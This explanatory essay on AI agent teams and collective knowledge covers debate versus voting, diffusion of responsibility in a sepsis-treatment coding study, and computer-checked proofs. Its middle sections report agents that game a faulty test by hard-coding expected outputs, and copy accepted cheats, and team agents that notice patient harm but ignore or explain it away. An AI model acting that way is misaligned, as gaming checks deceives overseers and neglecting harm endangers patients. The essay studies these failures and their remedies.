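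Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting. They gave seven sets of questions to teams of five copies of a small model and counted the votes either before or after debate.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
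| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote alone did better than debate and used less computation. But for Qwen, the difference came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent and two rounds of debate lowered that to 76. On the other six sets, the two methods were nearly equal, at 73.2 per cent for the vote and 73.4 for debate. With Llama, debate scored about two and a half points lower than the vote even without arithmetic.

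Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. They treat an agent's belief as something like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so it is right with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers and adds one matching ball for each. If those answers are also right 60 per cent of the time, three of the five new balls will be for the right answer on average, and the expected share of such balls is

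(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

This is the share the agent started with. A single debate may move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but the expected change in every round is zero. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.

Debate can lose the accuracy that agents would have gained by voting. If five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority answer is right 68 per cent of the time. If they debate until they all agree, and their average accuracy stays the same, the team is right only 60 per cent of the time, because its answer is the same as each member's.

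The theorem assumes that the other agents are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent reading their answers, and, more importantly, that the agent counts answers and ignores the arguments for them. People who followed that rule would, on average, do no better on the card puzzle after talking than before, much like Claidière's participants who could only show their answers. The theorem therefore allows debate between equals to raise average accuracy, but only if right answers come with more persuasive reasons than wrong ones. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, so the reasons these small models gave seem to have misled about as often as they helped.

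Choi and colleagues tried to make debate favour correct answers. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and in another they sometimes adopted the majority's answer. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose to between 75 and 76 per cent, which was still below the plain vote. The average reached 83 per cent when a program with access to the correct answers stopped agents from abandoning them. Real teams have no such program. The figure also overstates the benefit of debate, because an agent that guesses repeatedly and stops when it is right will do well without talking to other agents.

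Larger gains might come from agents that differ. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84 per cent on medical questions and the vote scored 82. With the same approach on school mathematics, debate did worse than the vote, scoring at most 89 per cent against 94. Debate did slightly better than a vote in Wunderlich's comparison, described earlier, which used a larger Llama model.

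In a 2026 experiment, Laddha and colleagues had small judging models, three at a time, criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. No team did better than its strongest member working alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0 per cent after debating, compared with 87.8 for one copy. The best team of different models scored 84.5 per cent, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to discuss, so an agent that is confident but wrong can persuade one that was right. The judges also had the reference answer, which left even less to discuss. The experiment tested only one form of debate, with models far smaller than the current best.

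### When checking is nobody's job

Agents can also fail to correct an error because each assumes the error is outside its own part of the work. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In their main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide how many missed cases to accept.

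One experiment compared a single agent doing the whole job with a team in which a manager divided it among eight programmer agents, who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's record on one task is therefore weak evidence of how safely a team of its copies will handle another.

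To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the agents' logs. It recorded whether anyone tested the finished program on real data, whether anyone noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and whether anyone then tried to fix it. Each finding had to include a supporting quotation. Teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. When team members did notice harm, they were more likely than single agents to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

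Averaged over the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Among runs that were similar in testing, discovery and repair, the difference was only 4 points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap. They may explain why single agents did better, but the researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them at random. The model that read the logs also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its reading. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap.

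Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to improve the teams' safety score. The table shows how much each change improved it over the ordinary team's, with the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis (points) | News (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Named safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

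One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing the work, and each programmer received it with their part of the task. Using both the safety lead and the specification was the most reliable remedy. The lead made testing and repair more common. The specification had little effect on how common either was, and probably worked by making each programmer more cautious.

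Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole, or requiring them to report concerns to the manager. Adding reviewers is evidently no substitute for giving one agent both the duty and the power to fix the result.

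On a third kind of task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical ratings of the Opus 4.1 team above those of a single agent. These teams all consisted of Claude models, and the study used the single agent's choice as the standard. Higher safety scores also came with higher costs or fewer readers, so the scores measure caution as much as correctness.

### How cheating spreads

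Agents on a team also learn from one another which rules they can break without being penalised. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

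OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put copies of the model in teams that shared a record of members' earlier programs, in which programs that passed the tests were marked "accepted". In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. In later rounds, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

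Some of the cheating had causes other than copying. The team instructions said that programs that passed the tests would be accepted. When Vaid showed that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, which explains why cheating began before any agent had an example to follow. A problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead the next to cheat, even without an example. A better-controlled test gave agents the same instructions and varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

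| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat had a large effect on three models but none on Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The tendency to copy a cheat therefore varies by model, and a developer could test for it before building a team.

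Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. When an audit note stated that a cheat's acceptance had been reversed, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission to cheat, but rejected cheats may still spread because their code shows how to pass a test that every honest program fails. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

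Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were still more likely to cheat later in the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. A new context therefore removed most of the effect, as it does for some errors agents make when reviewing their own work.

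Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels. He planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while the rest cheated 2 per cent of the time. But on another problem, there was no cheating in any of the 3,055 submissions, although those networks also contained a planted cheater.

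Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings that the test was faulty. In the networks, warnings held the cheating rate to 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without them. In small teams, the timing of the warning mattered. After a warning about a cheat with no label, 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the system had already accepted the cheat. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did if one teammate objected, and 2 did if two objected.

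These experiments concern rule-breaking in programming tasks, not honest mistakes, but they also show what happens when a team judges answers by a faulty standard. In the card puzzle, anyone can check the argument for turning over the 7. In these experiments, the only check the agents could see failed correct programs and passed incorrect ones, so an agent with a correct program had no way to show that it was correct. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

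### When talking adds correction

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion improves reasoning when people share incentives but disagree about something. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, found that disagreement helped even on a problem that calls for judgment. They gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate, and groups that began divided found the best candidate more often.

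That is a reason to have agents form their own judgments before they talk, so that any disagreement becomes visible. Saving an AI team's first answers takes almost no effort, and a designer can then compare a vote on them with the result of the debate. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants discounted facts that didn't fit their first preference, so it may be better for members to list their evidence before they say which option they favour. Sharing conclusions early also carries the risk Zollman described, that everyone abandons a good idea after seeing the same unlucky results.

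Independent judgments don't help much if nobody can tell which is right. An agent can convince the others with a program that passes a sound test or a proof that a computer can check. But in an obfuscated argument, an honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to point to the mistake. When agents can't show where a mistake is, discussion gives a persuasive agent as much chance to mislead the others as to correct them, and a vote on the answers they gave before talking is safer if most agents are likely to be right.

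Someone also has to be responsible for the overall result. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes social loafing, in which people make less effort in a group, often where no single member can be held responsible for a failure. In the sepsis experiment, the safety lead could be held responsible and had the authority to act.

The drug team would have needed all of this. The statistician's file listed the four patients' other medicines, and the pharmacologist's named the enzyme that clears the drug. Once both facts had been shared, the answer was easy to demonstrate, because anyone could have looked up whether the antifungal blocks that enzyme. But if each specialist had mentioned a given detail with probability 0.3, both facts would have come up in only 9 per cent of meetings. A reviewer responsible for the drug's overall safety could have asked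 for them.

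## Can a result be trusted if no single mind understands all of it?

A reviewer responsible for a whole drug file can at least read it, but much of modern science is too large for one person to go through. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors on the lifetime of a type of short-lived particle. Building the equipment, collecting the data and analysing it took more working years than one person has in a career. No author had all the evidence, and some did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

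### Who knows the result?

Philosophers have traditionally held that people know something only if they have good evidence for it themselves. By that standard, none of the 99 physicists knew the result they published. Hardwig rejected this conclusion because it would mean that much of modern science is not knowledge. He suggested instead that individuals may know a result by trusting colleagues who hold the rest of the evidence, or that the group may know it even though no member does. He thought the second view might be easier to accept, since it preserves the idea that whoever knows a result has the evidence for it.

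One reply is that evidence about the people behind a result also counts as evidence about the result. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists what an outsider can examine, including experts' track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. Hardwig accepts that people can have good reasons to trust a colleague, but those reasons are not the colleague's measurements, and they often depend on what other people say. Goldman adds that agreement among experts means little if they would all have followed the same leader whatever the leader said.

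The drug team's three specialists together had every fact needed to connect the antifungal with the liver injuries, yet it would be odd to say that the team knew of the danger. Whether a group knows something therefore depends on how it combines its members' evidence and on who checks the result. Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla add in *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014) that researchers at different sites make many judgement calls, and that afterwards nobody may be able to answer for all of them.

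Justification, reliability and understanding are different things. People are justified in believing a result if they have good reasons to, and a method is reliable if it usually gets things right. If a laboratory mixes up its samples and a regulator's file is misleading as a result, the regulator can be justified in believing the file and still be wrong. To understand a result is to grasp why it is true, well enough to explain it and to use the idea elsewhere. Hardwig's physicists could get justification from one another by trust, but not understanding, because learning from a reliable source that something is true does not explain why it is true.

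### A proof spread over 500 articles

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. A theorem called the classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) by Axiom, a company that develops AI for mathematics.

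Each article relied on theorems from other articles, and specialists trusted their colleagues to have proved them. Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. But the part about one family, the quasithin groups, depended on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages.

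In October 2026 Axiom released a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. Its staff gave dozens of AI agents a plan of the theorems to prove, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. They also found many small mistakes and 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true but had a faulty proof, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe the new proof, which takes a different route, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

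If the 34 problems were in 34 different articles, about 7 per cent of the 500 articles contained one. Multiplying the articles' chances of being sound, as in the formula for a chain of steps, would have put the chance of a flawless proof at practically zero. The proof was indeed flawed, but that was no reason to doubt the theorem, because a true statement can have a faulty proof, and mathematicians who understand a subject can often find another way to prove it.

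### Small contributions in public

The Polymath projects divided the work into much smaller pieces. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics, and asked them to post small ideas at once instead of working them out alone. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments. They then published a proof under the joint name D. H. J. Polymath. Everyone could read the whole discussion, and the finished paper was short enough for one specialist to follow, so understanding of the proof was not split among many people as it was with the classification.

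A later project studied gaps between prime numbers. In 2013 Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. Polymath's contributors reduced this bound to 4,680, and then to 246 with the help of a new method by James Maynard. They split the problem into linked parts, each of which passed only a few numbers to the next. Readers could see which results to doubt from a public table, which marked the values that nobody had confirmed and crossed out those that depended on a retracted calculation.

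People still had to check one another's work. Terence Tao later ran a project in the same style to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and volunteers filled in the details (Computational Complexity, a blog on theoretical computer science, 2026). Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians value being able to work with people they have never met. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of collaboration to a public platform where anyone's AI agent can contribute part of a proof.

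### Flyspeck

The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls fills more than about 74 per cent of space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined some 300 pages of argument with large computer calculations. Twelve referees spent several years checking it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was right, but could not confirm every calculation.

Hales then organised Flyspeck, a project to check the whole proof by computer, and it finished in 2014. One program, HOL Light, checked the written argument and hundreds of inequalities, while another, Isabelle, checked a list of the patterns that a counterexample might follow. Neither program could read the other's proofs, so people had to confirm that the statement HOL Light assumed was the one Isabelle had proved.

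Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the effort at about 20 working years. AI agents now do such work far more quickly:

| Theorem | Year finished | Lines of code | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | about 500,000 | about 20 working years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | 13 million | 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 2026 | 43.1 million | 24 days |

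The times are not strictly comparable, because the first is the amount of people's labour and the others are calendar days during which many agents worked in parallel.

### What a proof checker does

A proof checker accepts a step only if a fixed rule of logic allows it. For example, a proof that the square of an even number k is even fails the check if anything is missing. The checker needs the definition of "even" (k = 2m for some whole number m) and the algebra that turns k² into 2(2m²), with every rule of arithmetic traced back to a theorem or an axiom. It also needs the rule for concluding that k² is twice a whole number because 2m² is a whole number.

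In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. Its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how they found it or whether they understood it. Suppose only one in a million of an agent's attempts is right, and the checker accepts every right proof but also one wrong proof in a billion. By Bayes' rule, a proof that the checker accepts is about 99.9 per cent likely to be right. A better agent would mostly save time, since it would need fewer attempts. Proof checking can therefore work with agents that are usually wrong, whereas MAKER's votes on each move of the Towers of Hanoi needed agents that were right more often than not.

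This requires a checker that is hard to fool. If an agent could search for faults in the checker and get one wrong proof in a thousand accepted, the same proof would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being right. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI helped people find a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, although he has not seen an agent exploit one without being told to try.

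Users therefore run a proof through several checkers written by different programmers. This is N-version programming again, and Knight and Leveson's students showed that programmers working separately can make the same mistake. To address this, Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a false proof. His proof assumes set theory, so the remaining trust rests on assumptions that most mathematicians already accept.

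### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It came with a four-page note and no paper, as Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

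No referee could have read that, but within a day outsiders had checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they confirmed:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
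- The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, including con-leche.

The statement is especially trustworthy because other people wrote it before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit Alpöge's argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same statements, and six checkers accepted it.

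These checks did not depend on knowing which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude, and they did not explain the proof. The commentator Alberto Romero (2026) writes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others in classical language but does not yet prove any of them outright.

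A method more reliable than any referee therefore justifies mathematicians in believing the Riemann hypothesis before they understand why it is true. The physicists Hardwig describes at least understood their own parts of the experiment.

### Whether the theorem says what its author meant

A checker cannot verify that the formal statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A programmer might write it in Lean for all "natural numbers", but in Lean these include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

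People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. It is more dangerous if a programmer makes the opposite mistake and accidentally adds an assumption that nothing can satisfy, because the theorem is then true and easy to prove but applies to nothing.

Long definitions make such mistakes harder to find. The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's agents could not have proved it. This reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, which would add groups that don't belong on the list and make the theorem easier to prove.

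Sometimes the Lean code proves less than the paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so the computer check does not establish the main result. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the main result had been checked.

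Checking a statement still takes much less work than checking a proof, and it is the part that needs human judgement. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems that write formal proofs, likewise has the kernel check whether a proof is valid and people review what it means. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that hurried attempts to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

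### A team of agents and one mathematician

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a proof that shows what understanding can add. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields, and the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted averages for these groups. One prediction was that, in imaginary quadratic fields, the average number of elements x with 5x = 0 is exactly 2. Cogentic, a team of AI agents guided by the number theorist Carlo Pagano, proved this prediction.

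*谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how the agents worked. In each round, a coordinator split the problem into several directions, and separate agents tried to prove something in each. One group of reviewers then examined the drafts one at a time, while another compared all the drafts from the round, looking for shared mistakes. Both groups had to treat every step as wrong and every citation as fake until proven otherwise. If a draft failed but contained a sound intermediate result, the system checked that result again and saved it in a permanent record, along with the dead ends. The coordinator could not favour any mathematical approach.

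This design addresses several problems other teams have had. Separate drafts preserve different approaches, the second group of reviewers looks for correlated errors, and the record keeps partial results that a summary might lose. But DeepMind has not published a comparison with a single agent given the same computation, so the result does not show how much the division of labour contributed.

The agents first showed that the average grows no faster than a power of a logarithm, then that it has a fixed upper limit, and finally that it is exactly 2. An important step was to pair each x with a second element y and require that 2x = y and 2y = −x. Together these give 4x = −x, so 5x = 0. These conditions turned a problem of degree five into two linked problems of degree three, which mathematicians already knew how to handle better.

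Pagano worked out the central idea only after the agents had completed the proof. He then generalised it from 5 to every odd prime and gave the general method back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of a theorem from 1971 and to prove the main result of a second paper. Another system, Aletheia2, used it to improve a bound for the prime 7. The agents might have generalised the method without him, but in this case a person's understanding of the proof led to several further results.

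DeepMind reports that Cogentic also wrote the main theorems of both papers in Lean and that they passed the check. But Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that DeepMind had not posted that code by 5 December. Radar Digital points out in *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) that outsiders could therefore read all 261 pages of argument but could not yet compare the formal statements with the intended ones, as they had for the Riemann hypothesis.

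### Fields without a proof checker

A drug regulator has no equivalent of Lean's kernel to check a result. A program could confirm that a conclusion follows from a list of premises, but not that the list is complete or that four patients took the antifungal. Without a formal check, trust in the result again depends on how reliable the contributors are and on the record of how they reached their verdicts.

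Even a cautious review record can mislead readers about how many reviewers judged a proof. *Viva La Vida* (2026) examines a system in which AI models, not a proof checker, reviewed attempted proofs. In one case, an agent wrongly claimed to have solved a problem, and three models reviewed its attempt. Two found real flaws. The third never gave a verdict because of a software error, and the system recorded that as a rejection. This kept a bad proof out, but the record showed three independent judgements when there were only two. If the proof had been correct, the same rule could have counted a software error as a mathematical objection.

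A useful record would therefore state who checked each part, what they examined and why they reached their verdict, and would distinguish "rejected" from "not checked". For a drug review, it would also link each claim to its data, so that a second laboratory could repeat a measurement without repeating the whole review. Someone also has to answer for the whole. A paper on the zeta function (Claude, August 2026) lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, but two mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Alpöge, studied the result and take responsibility for communicating it. That partly meets the objection about accountability, provided they have understood enough to answer questions.

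### One mind and many inspectors

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that one person can develop a difficult proof and still miss a flaw in it. Wiles worked on it for about seven years, mostly in secret, and announced it in June 1993. Before the announcement, he had explained a large part of it to a colleague, Nick Katz, and neither noticed anything wrong. According to Simon Singh's history *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997), the journal divided the manuscript among six referees after the announcement. Katz, now responsible for only one section, questioned Wiles about it line by line and found a serious gap.

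Close inspection of one part revealed a gap that an overview had missed, but the referees could not fill it. Wiles repaired the proof in 1994, with the help of a former student, by returning to an approach he had abandoned. To do that, he had to know how the parts fitted together and why he had given up on that approach, which no referee of a single section needed to know.

Inspecting parts works well when each part makes a precise claim that a reader can judge on its own, as in a mathematical proof. It works less well when the fault lies between the parts, as in the drug review, or when someone can spread the fault across so many parts that nobody can find it, as in Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments. A single agent who understands the whole has a better chance of noticing a fault between parts. But people and AI systems tend to check their own work with the same assumptions that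 produced it, and a fluent explanation can hide a mistake from the person giving it.

A proof checker changes this comparison because it can catch a single agent's errors as easily as a team's. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes using AI and Lean to verify his own papers. He can keep a whole argument in view and still submit it to a check that does not depend on his assumptions, though he has to make sure that the formal theorem matches the one in his paper.
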